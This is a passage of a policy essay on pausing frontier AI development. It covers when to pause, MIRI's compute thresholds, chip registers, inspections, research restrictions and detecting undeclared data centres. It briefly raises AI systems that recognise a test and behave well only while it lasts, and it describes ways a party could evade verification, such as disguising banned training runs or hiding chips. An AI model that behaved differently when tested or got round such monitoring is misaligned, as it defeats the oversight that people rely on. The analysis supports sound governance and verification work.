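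The loss also depends on how fast AI progresses. If the period at full speed lasts 36 months instead of 18, customers wait 48 months for any service, and the five-year loss rises from 13% to 43%. Growth in compute matters less. If an agency froze the number of chips, the replay would again need half of them for capability research, but safety researchers would learn only about a fifth more slowly during it.

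### Planning without agreed probabilities

If an agency's members agreed on how likely each level of research productivity was, they could calculate each rule's average result and choose the best rule. Under deep uncertainty, they need methods that don't require those probabilities.

One way to choose the start and length of a pause is to judge every plan by its worst outcome. Gan's guarantee works this way, since it must hold at the lowest research productivity that the regulator cannot rule out. The guarantee is useless if the regulator cannot rule out zero productivity, because at zero no amount of waiting makes the last system safe enough.

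Without such a lower limit, the method can also give strange advice. If research is fruitless, a one-year pause raises the risk from 75% to 75.7%. A planner who considered only this worst case would refuse to pause, even though the pause lowers the risk by 35 percentage points if research goes as assumed.

Minimax regret avoids this by measuring how far each choice could fall short of the best choice for the same circumstances. In the table's four cases, pausing for a year falls short by at most 0.7 points, while not pausing can fall short by 58, so minimax regret favors the pause. This result depends on which cases the planner includes, and adding one in which a secret project overtakes everybody during the pause could reverse it.

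An adaptive plan relies on later information instead. The parties agree in advance what they will watch (signposts) and which readings will make them act (triggers). For AI that automates AI research, Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026) suggests setting thresholds at which the automation probably poses severe risks and giving companies incentives to respond if they cross one. According to the post, fast progress towards full automation has empirical support, but its effect on the pace of AI is less clear, which is a good reason to prepare a response without starting it yet. The version published by IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends using the American dialogue with China to prepare verification methods before they are needed. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) similarly recommends that governments avoid overregulating AI now while they build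 the ability to regulate it well later.

All of this preparation costs little compared with a pause, and most of it would be useful under any of the rules above. But a trigger needs to leave enough time to act. At full speed in Gan's scenario, the hazard passes the cap in month 13, and three quarters of the danger falls in the last three of the 18 months. A yearly review would take place in month 12, just before the hazard passed the cap, and the next would come in month 24, after the danger was over. An agency that lets development resume should therefore hold a review at each step up in capability as well as on fixed dates.

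Bostrom models a plan in which test results determine when to launch, with a test each time researchers have cut the risk by another fifth. The decision-makers start with seven possible levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, and consider them equally likely, so their initial estimate is the average, 50%. A system's chance of failing a test equals its level of risk. One pass lowers the estimate to about 20% and one failure raises it to about 80%, not counting any reduction in risk from researchers' work in the meantime. The decision-makers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, which they couldn't do with a fixed delay.

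The tests in this model separate terrible systems from tolerable ones, but they cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The model also leaves out systems that recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts.

### An adaptive speed limit

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a more general version of the problem. A society can learn about a technology by using more of it, which may do irreversible harm, or by waiting, which postpones the benefits. A company controls the technology and gains more from success, or suffers less from failure, than everyone else. It may also know things that the regulator does not.

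A small example shows why the order of steps matters. Suppose full use of a technology is worth +10 if it is safe and −30 if it is dangerous, and there is a 30% chance that it is dangerous. The expected value of immediate full use is 7 − 9, or −2, so a regulator who had to choose immediately should forbid it. Now suppose that a tenth of full use would reveal whether the technology is dangerous. If it is, society loses 3 and stops. Otherwise, society proceeds to full use and gains 10. The expected value is now 7 − 0.9, or 6.1.

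Koh and Sanguanmoo let the regulator use taxes, caps or any combination of them, and look for the policy with the best guaranteed result, whatever the company knows. That policy is what they call an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information, and forbids the company to go any faster. The company may do as it likes below the limit, which the regulator recalculates as new information arrives.

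The company is more eager to expand than society is, so if it goes slower than the limit, it must have a reason to be careful. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that leaving the company this freedom serves society at least as well as having the regulator choose the speed. Their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) reached a similar result for quotas that change with the regulator's beliefs.

They also prove that, of the policies with such a guarantee, this is the only one the regulator would never later want to replace, provided the technology has a finite number of levels. This matters for a pause because a government that promises to wait exactly ten years may find after five that the promise no longer makes sense, and other governments know this when they sign. A limit that responds to new information gives them less reason to expect a broken promise.

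The result also holds if waiting gives people time to make the technology safer, which is the main purpose of a pause. If the regulator's own best plan is to halt progress for five years, the speed limit is zero for those five years, so the theorem does not favour slow progress over a complete halt. An agency can use the theorem to turn its judgment of the danger into a rule, but it has to make that judgment itself. Koh and Sanguanmoo say it is still an open question where to set the limits, who should decide and how to enforce them.

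Their model has one regulator and one company, whereas an agency would have to get several suspicious governments to accept the same estimate of the danger every time it moved the limit. Plan A is fairly close to this in practice, with a capability ceiling that the United States and China raise together. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Plan A co-author Larsen describes spreading development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

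### Stopping early or stopping late

MIRI would set a low limit from the start. Scher and colleagues propose banning new training runs above 10^24 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation), about a quarter of the amount already used for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. They chose a cautious figure because nobody can predict at what size a model becomes dangerous. They add that chips will spread to more places over time, and that states without large secret AI facilities may build them once they understand how superintelligence would affect their power.

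Bostrom prefers the opposite order, which is to quickly build a system that is ready to become superintelligent and then pause before using it widely. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research on the finished system to be very fast for a few weeks or months and fairly fast for about a year, before returning to roughly its earlier rate for several years. A pause of months or a few years would therefore provide most of the benefit. Plan A also pauses late, so that expert-level AI can do the research.

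Gan tests when a twelve-month pause does the most good. If early knowledge keeps its value, the best time is the very beginning, whether research productivity stays constant or triples as the systems improve. Waiting helps appreciably only if productivity triples and half of the early knowledge becomes useless. The best start is then month 9, which lowers the risk by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for a pause at the beginning. So even under assumptions that favour a late pause, an agency that starts nine months too early gives up only three percentage points of risk reduction.

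Starting too late is much worse. The next table uses Gan's equations with constant productivity and the assumption that the company moves its compute from capability research to safety for the year.

| Start of the twelve-month pause | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Month 0 | 15% |
| Month 10 | 25% |
| Month 15 | 50% |
| Month 17 | 81% |
| No pause | 75% |

Delaying the start of the pause from month 15 to month 17 changes it from very helpful to harmful, because the company then spends the year of the pause with a system that is already dangerous. An agency could easily be wrong by two months about where it is on this path.

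Plan A addresses this by keeping the systems in guarded data centres while they work. This could change the result, because Gan's figures don't include such protection. The guards would have to cut the danger from the waiting system by about a third just for the pause in month 17 to do no harm. Before relying on a late pause, the agency would mainly need to establish whether the guards could achieve that reduction or a much larger one. Kokotajlo does not treat this question as settled. Rodriguez and Cox report that he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the world follows Plan A.

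A late pause also has to hold when breaking it is easiest. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) points out that more and more companies and countries would acquire the necessary compute and software during the 2030s. One secret project might then go from the permitted level to superintelligence within a week. Each government would know that the others could do this, and might decide to go first. If the agreement collapsed, the resulting race would be faster and more dangerous than one today. Forethought adds that this is a minor drawback for people who think that racing now would almost certainly kill everyone, since they have little to lose. It is a much bigger drawback for people who think that slower, unregulated progress would probably go well.

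The best argument against an early pause is that governments may not keep it up for long enough. If they will tolerate only ten years, and human researchers solve little in that time, they will resume with most of the danger still ahead and their tolerance for a pause used up. If they wait before pausing, a vast number of expert AI systems might be able to work on the research during those ten years. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call to pause giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because stronger systems have since taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. This is a fair judgment of the past three years, but it is weak evidence about the next step if most of the danger comes near the end, as in Gan's scenario.

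Someone who expects the agreement to last only a few years therefore has a reason to delay it, while someone who thinks it can last for decades has little reason to wait. Because no one can reliably tell where the danger begins, stopping too early seems wiser than stopping too late. An agency could begin with a low ceiling and raise it in small steps, each time after researchers had tested the current systems and shown that the safeguards could contain the next ones. In the first years, it would give up some of the help that stronger AI could provide. The agency could raise a ceiling that proved too low at the next review, but correcting one that proved too high might require it to recover every copy of a model already in use.

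## Inspecting declared chips, data centres and research

A low ceiling on capability helps only if each party can check that the others stay under it. Since nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities, the proposals limit things that inspectors can count, mainly chips and the operations they perform. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), by the UN's scientific advisers, describes compute as one of the most promising things to verify, partly because developers cannot build frontier AI without it.

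The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, objects that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology and countries compete over its inputs, such as compute, chip factories and talent. This is a good argument against counting AI systems, but a weaker one against MIRI's draft, in which Scher and colleagues mostly count the inputs. Inspectors could check chips much more easily than talent.

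### Declaring and counting the chips

The draft measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Any connected group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule affects very few individuals.

If a company has 10,000 H100s in one data centre, its government must enter them in a register within 120 days of the agreement's start, giving their location, type, number, serial numbers and connections. The government updates the register at least every 90 days. Inspectors visit the building, compare the chips with the register, and can set up cameras to check that none leave. If the company wants to move some chips, the agency must receive 14 days' notice and approve the transfer. A broken chip counts as a working one until the agency certifies its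 destruction, since a company could otherwise report chips as scrap and use them elsewhere. The company keeps its building and chips. Owners of smaller groups of chips may have to move theirs into a larger data centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

The agency also has to track new chips from the factory onwards. This is easier than in most industries because Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them. Inspectors would follow each chip through manufacture, packaging and sale until it is installed at a declared site. The agency could also cap yearly production, so that no country can stockpile huge numbers of chips and then leave the agreement.

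China's growing chip industry makes chips harder to track, and Taiwan's status makes tracking them politically awkward. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the nuclear arrangement, in which Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts inspections under a deal with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

Inspectors already do similar work on a large scale. The IAEA runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and has over 23,000 seals on nuclear material and equipment, and the US government stations two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant in the country. Counting declared chips seems quite feasible. But the register covers only what governments declare, so finding anything else would depend on intelligence services and whistleblowers.

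### Checking what the chips are doing

Most declared chips would go on running existing models, and inspectors would have to make sure that nobody used them for a forbidden training run. The draft sets these limits:

| Size of training run | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | Up to 7.3 days |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 7.3 days to 2 years |
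| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | More than 2 years |

The times follow from the speed of the chips. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second at the low precision that suits AI training. Scher and colleagues assume that it achieves half of this in practice, so 16 of them perform about 1.58 × 10^16 a second:

10^22 / (1.58 × 10^16) = about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

A run of 10^24 FLOP is a hundred times larger than one of 10^22 FLOP and takes two years. The owner of an unmonitored group of chips could therefore train small models freely but would find a banned run impractical.

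This scheme has a gap for the many powerful models that developers have already released for anyone to download. The draft bans further training of these models above 10^23 FLOP, but sixteen H100s could pass that limit in 73 days without any inspector seeing it, provided the model fits in their memory.

A declared data centre could break the main limit much faster. The company with 10,000 H100s could complete a banned run in about 28 hours, so an inspector who came once a month would probably miss it. The run would use only 0.3% of the data centre's annual capacity. The checks therefore have to be continuous and account for nearly everything the chips do.

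For a run between the two thresholds, the developer must first give the agency its training code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. The agency can ask for copies of the model during training and stop the run if the model shows worrying abilities. It can also make exceptions for work such as safety evaluations and medical technology.

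For everything else, inspectors need to tell training from inference. One promising method uses the connections between chips. When thousands of chips train a model together, they constantly exchange corrections to its weights, which can total hundreds of gigabytes at each step. A chip that answers a user's question sends out only a little text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could run a chatbot, but many groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would need to check the cables but not read any code.

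Another method is for the operator to declare every job and for inspectors to re-run a sample. Suppose a company disguises a banned run as 100 ordinary jobs, and a re-run always exposes a false declaration. If inspectors re-run a random 3% of all jobs, they have a 95% chance of catching at least one false declaration. But they must do the re-runs in a data centre that both governments trust with the company's code and data, and none exists.

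If the agency cannot establish what some chips are doing, the draft requires the owner to switch them off, and inspectors confirm that they stay off.

All this assumes that inference is fairly harmless. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that running existing models would not obviously advance superintelligence much. But in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in which, according to IFP, they claim that the companies are close to fully automating AI research. If they are right, inspectors would also have to examine what the models were working on, and Scher and colleagues are unsure how well such checks would work.

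### How the limits erode

Better algorithms weaken every one of these limits. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, the time until a run that matches today's banned size falls below the monitored threshold is:

3^t = 100, so t = ln 100 / ln 3 = 4.2 years

| Years of progress | FLOP needed to match a 10^24 run today | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years |
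| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days |
| 4.2 | 10^22 | 7 days |

The agreement would not necessarily fail after 4.2 years, because Scher and colleagues deliberately set the ban below the size of training run they consider dangerous. If, for example, a dangerous system needed 10^27 FLOP with today's methods, and methods became three times as efficient each year, a developer could train it with less than 10^24 FLOP after 6.3 years. After 10.5 years, the developer would not have to report the run. A sudden advance as large as the transformer would shorten either period by nearly two years.

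The agency could lower its limits every year to keep up. But the cap on unmonitored chips would also have to fall by two-thirds each year, from 16 H100s to less than one in about two and a half years. Eventually, inspectors would have to monitor ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

This is their main reason for restricting research. Limits on research can be worthwhile even if some progress continues. If they slowed the fall in required compute to 1.5-fold a year, the margin would last 11.4 years instead of 4.2. But progress would have to be slower than about 17% a year for the margin to last through a 30-year pause, and nobody knows whether a ban could achieve that.

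### Restricting research

The draft restricts research into more powerful or efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many small sites, better AI chips, and better ways to manufacture them. Research on applications such as drug discovery or climate modelling stays legal as long as it does not advance general abilities. A division of the agency decides which research is restricted and which restricted work may continue under supervision.

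To check that nobody is doing forbidden research, American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do it or who now work in a neighbouring field. They would track where these people are employed and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Inspectors who approve medium-sized training runs would also look for unfamiliar techniques in the code, which would be evidence of forbidden research.

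Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that probably only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. Two governments could plausibly track a group that size. Tracking the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences would be much harder, and tracking the millions who know the basics would be impossible.

The agency could also give researchers a reason to cooperate. From 1994, the International Science and Technology Center kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs so that they would not sell their skills to other countries. Many AI researchers would need new work after a pause began, and some of them could move to alignment research.

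The scheme is weakest against a small group with a good idea. A few people with 16 H100s could carry out 50 training runs a year without passing the monitored threshold, which is plenty for testing new algorithms. Scher and colleagues concede that such a group might need only common hardware. They still expect legal restrictions to help, because most researchers want to keep their jobs and obey the law, and progress is slower when people cannot publish, raise money or recruit openly. That seems right for companies and universities, but it is less reassuring if a government supports the secret work.

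### The objection about surveillance

An authoritarian government could abuse the agency's powers to track chips and interview scientists, for example by using the list of AI researchers to intimidate critics or by calling inconvenient work "restricted". Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. They also propose narrow legal powers, international control and openness about how officials use those powers. Governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict the publication of nuclear research, they note.

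The comparison with one to ten people persuades only those who think someone might soon build superintelligence and keep control of it. Anyone who doubts that superintelligence is near would see new police powers and little benefit. MIRI expects that nobody would control the system, so its stronger argument is that extinction would be worse than the abuses. Even if one of these arguments is right, researchers in countries that misuse the rules would still need protection, and the states where safeguards matter most are the least likely to respect them.

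The plan's chip rules would barely affect most people. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful training run spread over scattered machines reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used proper AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of all the world's phones and computers, which no government could arrange secretly. For now, the agency can leave home computers alone. If progress cut the requirement threefold each year, after four years it would be around 0.1% of the world's devices, which is still millions of them. Research limits are partly a way to avoid ever having to monitor those devices, though they would require closely watching a few thousand specialists.

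### Publishing the research instead

Plan A, which pauses much later, treats research in almost the opposite way. Its "total research transparency" would let anyone in the world read nearly all the code, experiments and documentation of frontier AI projects, though model weights and some of the data would stay secret.

The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* separates two kinds of data centre. Inference data centres may run only approved models. Training and experiments take place in research data centres, where American and Chinese monitors make sure the companies record everything they do. Any member of the public can buy compute there and run experiments on the latest models. To protect the weights, the plan limits outgoing data to about one megabyte a second and makes all of it public. At that speed, a thief using the whole connection would need 23 days to copy a model with a trillion weights,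 stored in two bytes each.

An evaluator at METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' risks, explains in Planned Obsolescence why making research public would help inspectors. For a recent report on several companies, METR had to show in advance how each question related to the risk of misalignment, so it could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. For months, only a small group at METR could see and discuss all the answers. One employee who tested a company's systems from the inside spent three weeks hiding the results from a manager. An international inspector who could ask only about violations on an agreed list would have the same trouble noticing a danger missing from the list. If all the research were public, thousands of outsiders, including competitors, could spot it.

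Making research transparent also lets secret projects read it. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* gives rough guesses of how much algorithmic progress would leak. Under total transparency, 67% would. If researchers worked inside a guarded site but could go home, and auditors released edited reports, 47% would leak. If the researchers could not leave or communicate with the outside, 14% would.

Suppose the official laboratories went on improving threefold a year and a secret project gained only what leaked. The hundredfold gap between the two thresholds would then close in 6.3 years with total transparency, 8.9 years with the guarded site, and 30 years with the sealed one. Plan A also aims to slow the discovery of new algorithms, but it still favours openness because it treats bad regulation as a bigger worry than secret projects.

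Companies would lose very valuable trade secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead. The METR evaluator therefore expects a more limited system of outside audits. Companies might also avoid safety research that could embarrass them, since they could not hide the results.

The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* itself includes a shutdown like MIRI's as a fourth option. Inspectors could enforce it without seeing any algorithms, which is an advantage under a full pause. But publishing the safety research would let outsiders judge whether that research was succeeding. The agency could reasonably publish most alignment work while withholding any result that also made training much cheaper.

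### What inspectors could use today

Most of the technology for these checks is unfinished. The table follows the assessments by Scher and Thiergart.

| Method | Readiness | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Available now | Inspectors need access to the buildings |
| Interviewing staff | Available now | Witnesses need protection |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Needs small changes to existing equipment | New training methods may need less communication |
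| Secure processors added to existing chips | Under two years to design and test, then installation | They must resist tampering by a state |
| Chips that report their own location | Needs more secure chips | Whoever extracts a chip's secret key can fake its location |
| Re-running declared jobs | Needs a jointly trusted data centre | The jobs contain secrets |
| Recognising training from power use | Doubtful against a determined state | Operators can disguise their work |

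Those development times count from when the work is funded. In 2025 Scher and colleagues cited an estimate, then more than a year old, that secure monitoring features inside chips would take two to five years to develop. They knew of no significant progress since that estimate. A group of Chinese and Western researchers returned to the question on 24 November 2026 in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They divide the methods into three complementary types: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. They find that the methods vary in maturity, and that the two countries need more research and testing to identify arrangements both could accept.

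A pause could still begin before the better methods are ready. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace missing technology, and owners can switch off chips that nobody knows how to monitor. Switching them off would end some useful AI services, but the limits would hold. Getting governments to allow so much access is the harder problem.

### What inspections give away

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspectors' access is the main obstacle to arms control in general. In their model, one state can arm in secret and another wants to check that it does not. Inspections must be thorough enough to be likely to detect cheating, without revealing so much that the inspecting state gains a large military advantage. If the least access that would satisfy one side is more than the most the other can safely give, no agreement is possible, even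 when both would be better off with one.

Iraq before the 2003 war is their starkest example. It still obstructed inspectors looking for weapons it no longer had, mainly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the security service that had hidden the weapons programmes. That service also protected Saddam, and the CIA had reportedly used earlier inspections to contact people who were plotting a coup. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. An AI agency could make the same mistake with a country that refused to let inspectors into a military data centre.

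Countries have done better at arms control when they could check compliance without entering each other's facilities. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because inspectors would have seen how small its stocks of war material were.

AI data centres are large and easy to recognise from outside, but inspectors cannot see from there what the computers are doing. The same building may hold a chatbot, a commercial secret and a military programme. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that an inspector could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its compute, where the bottlenecks are, and how a leading laboratory organises its work. The United States would have the most to expose, because almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI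 computing clusters were there in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

The best way to protect secrets during inspections is to measure something that reveals only whether the other side is complying. In the early 1980s American negotiators wanted the right to inspect Soviet missile sites anywhere and at any time, until they realised they could not accept the same inspections at home. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles instead relied partly on a sensor at the exit of a missile factory, which showed whether a missile was of the banned type but revealed nothing about the design of the others. Limiting the speed of connections between chips is a close equivalent, because it prevents large-scale training without showing inspectors what the chips compute.

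Coe and Vaynman also suggest a neutral inspector who reports only whether a state is complying, although each side has to trust that the other has not recruited the inspector's staff. MIRI's draft gives up most of this protection, since its agency must pass everything it learns to both the United States and China. The draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites such as military data centres, but smaller countries may find this unfair if only the great powers have many such sites.

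Countries could also improve satellites and other monitoring methods that need no cooperation. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), which deals with arms control in general, warns that this does not always make agreement easier, because the same information can give the country that holds it a military advantage. Daley adds that AI makes the problem worse, because a country has to consider what its rival might use future models to infer from harmless-looking records that inspectors collect today. Daley would therefore build the monitoring equipment so that the inspected country can verify what data the equipment collected, kept and passed on, but acknowledges that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state.

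### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so some events would need an on-site inspection. Among other disagreements, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty and spying a government was willing to accept, not a scientific calculation.

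Daley explains how technical doubts were used in the political fight over a nuclear test ban. A country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity, but nobody was sure how practical this was. Opponents of a ban assumed the easiest conditions for cheating and called the treaty unverifiable, while supporters stressed how difficult the trick would be and what would happen to a country caught using it. An AI agreement would face the same argument over every new method of training on scattered chips. Fear of spying limits inspections, which leaves doubts about whether countries are complying. Opponents then use those doubts to demand inspections that the other side fears even more.

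Daley recommends that the two sides test monitoring methods together before they negotiate, and agree in advance on what kinds of cheating the tests should cover. Over two decades, an international group of scientists did this for nuclear explosions and laid the foundations for the monitoring system of the 1996 test-ban treaty. Tests of AI monitoring would have to produce usable results within months and be repeated as the technology changed.

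The negotiators of 1963 banned all nuclear tests except those underground. Underground testing continued, and in 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed only to limit the size of the explosions. Governments that could not agree on how to inspect AI research might similarly limit large data centres but not algorithms. Such a treaty would be much easier to verify, and it could give them a few years to negotiate the rest. But if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, then after 4.2 years developers could match the runs banned at the start with about a hundredth of the computing power, and would no longer need an inspector's approval.

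## Finding undeclared projects through intelligence

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre, at Tuwaitha, but they checked only the material Iraq had declared, which they correctly found to be in order. After the war, inspectors discovered a large secret weapons programme, part of it in other buildings at the same centre.

An agency that watched only declared data centres would miss secret ones. A country with a secret site can keep every rule at its declared ones, so its compliance there is almost no evidence that it is hiding nothing elsewhere. Scher and colleagues therefore propose two searches. Each government first looks for undeclared chips on its own territory. Other governments then check that it has not overlooked or hidden any. The second search is much harder, because the government being checked controls the police, the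 power company and the records.

### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. The chips come from a few factories, and a project that spreads its work over many buildings still needs them. The agency can add up the chips ever made, subtract those it has seen installed or destroyed, and look for the rest.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) shows how many AI chips can be traced using public information. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. About 1.1 million of the others are in China, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million chips, or 5% of the total, would remain unaccounted for after further work. Governments could trace more, because they can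 demand sales records from chipmakers, server companies and distributors. This helps explain why the AI Futures Project thinks only 1.5% would remain unaccounted for.

The agency will never account for every chip. Even if it correctly accounted for 99% of the 20.2 million chips, 202,000 would be missing, enough for twenty sites with 10,000 chips each. Some of the missing chips would be broken, in a warehouse or lost through clerical errors.

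But a discrepancy can show inspectors where to ask questions. In the 1990s, UN inspectors learned from suppliers that Iraq had imported dozens of tonnes of the material used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could have needed. Iraq could not explain this, and in July 1995 it admitted that it had produced biological warfare agents. There may be a similar lead in the chip trade. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg reporting suggesting that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported from Nvidia. In its 2025 list of methods, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* extends the search to suppliers of the other specialised equipment that data centres need.

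Smuggled chips are harder to count. Scher and colleagues think between 100,000 and a million H100s have probably reached China this way. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' figures implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI makes two separate estimates, one from evidence of chips leaving the legal trade and one from resale inside China. Every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so a large gap between the estimates would show that one of them is wrong.

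Scher and colleagues propose sending monitors to the largest groups of chips first. On the agreement's first day, monitors would go to every data centre with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. They would reach groups above 1,000 by day 10, groups above 100 by day 100, and the rest, down to 16, within two years. Most chips are in a few very large data centres, so the first visits would cover the majority. Larger groups are also more dangerous because they can train models faster. 100,000 H100s could complete a banned training run in under three hours, while 100 would need four months. Intelligence services would have to start locating chips well before the agreement took effect so that monitors would know where to go.

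If the agency tracks every new chip from the factory, it needs to find only the chips that were already hidden when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this is much easier than an endless search.

### What satellites and electricity meters can show

Scher and colleagues rated how useful each source is for checking another country. The next table gives their ratings, with a column for each site size in H100-equivalents.

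| Source | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and supply records | High | High | High | High |
| Black-market monitoring | High | High | High | High |
| Whistleblowers | High | High | High | High |
| Inspections | High | High | High | Some |
| Interviews | Some | Some | Some | Some |
| Satellite and aerial images | High | Some | Little | Little |
| Electricity use | High | Little | Little | Little |

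These are judgments, not measurements, but other research supports the one about satellites. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, and the cooling towers that remove the heat look odd on a fairly small building. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have cooling towers, compared with 3% of smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that searches satellite images for data centres. In its test, it found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. That is a single public study, and intelligence agencies may well do better.

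The test did not involve anyone trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a government could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult. At the chip speeds Scher and colleagues assume, a training run of 10^27 FLOP would take more than three years on 10,000 H100s and less than four months on 100,000.

Electricity records may reveal much smaller sites than the table suggests. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling use about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households. About 943,000 American commercial buildings average 25 kilowatts or more, so this level of use isn't enough to identify an AI site. The timing is more revealing, because most businesses use far less power at night, while AI training runs around the clock.

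Parshall measures how steadily a site uses electricity by its load factor, which is average use divided by peak use. It is about 0.5 for a typical business and close to 1 for a site that runs constantly. In a sample of 796 buildings averaging more than 50 kilowatts, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If the same share held for all of the roughly 492,000 buildings of that size, inspectors would have about 3,700 to visit, and a nationally representative model suggests far fewer. Some larger sites would need a visit whatever their records showed. In many of Parshall's scenarios, the total number of inspections is still similar to the roughly 30,000 that America's workplace safety agency makes each year.

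Utilities have tracked down hidden electricity use before. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. Parshall estimates that each site used 20 to 40 kilowatts. The power company compared the electricity entering each part of its network with the amount its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

However, the company wanted to find the thieves, whereas a government running its own secret project would control the records that foreign inspectors relied on. Parshall's method also covers only power from the grid. It therefore seems very promising for catching private groups, but less so for reassuring the US and China about each other. Outsiders can see a large project's power lines from space without anyone's permission. Scher and colleagues also suggest inspecting every aluminium smelter and desalination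 plant, since these use as much electricity as a big data centre.

### People who know

A secret data centre needs researchers, electricians, cooling engineers and suppliers, any of whom might talk. Suppose, for illustration, that 500 people know about a project and each has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.995^500 = 92%

With only 20 people, it is 10%. The calculation assumes that people decide independently, which is optimistic for a state project that chooses loyal staff and watches them. Still, it suggests that whistleblowers are most useful against large projects, and that the "high" rating for the smallest sites is generous.

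People who expose secret projects also take great risks. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed details of Israel's nuclear weapons programme to a British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. An agency that wanted such people to come forward would need a safe way to contact them and governments willing to take in their families. Scher and colleagues propose that national leaders describe reporting hidden chips as a patriotic or humanitarian duty. That might persuade a company's employees, but a government hiding its own project would be unlikely to encourage people to expose it.

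Inspectors can also interview people who have not come forward. For example, they can ask cooling engineers which buildings they have worked on and compare the answers with the register. Scher and colleagues consider interviews very useful to a government searching its own territory but only somewhat useful to foreigners, who would mostly make spot checks.

States can use their own spies to look for undeclared projects. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that AI will make technical intelligence cheap and widely available while flooding the world with disinformation and noise, and that human sources will become more important as a result. That seems plausible for a pause agency, which would have to deal with convincing fake documents and images as well as honest mistakes.

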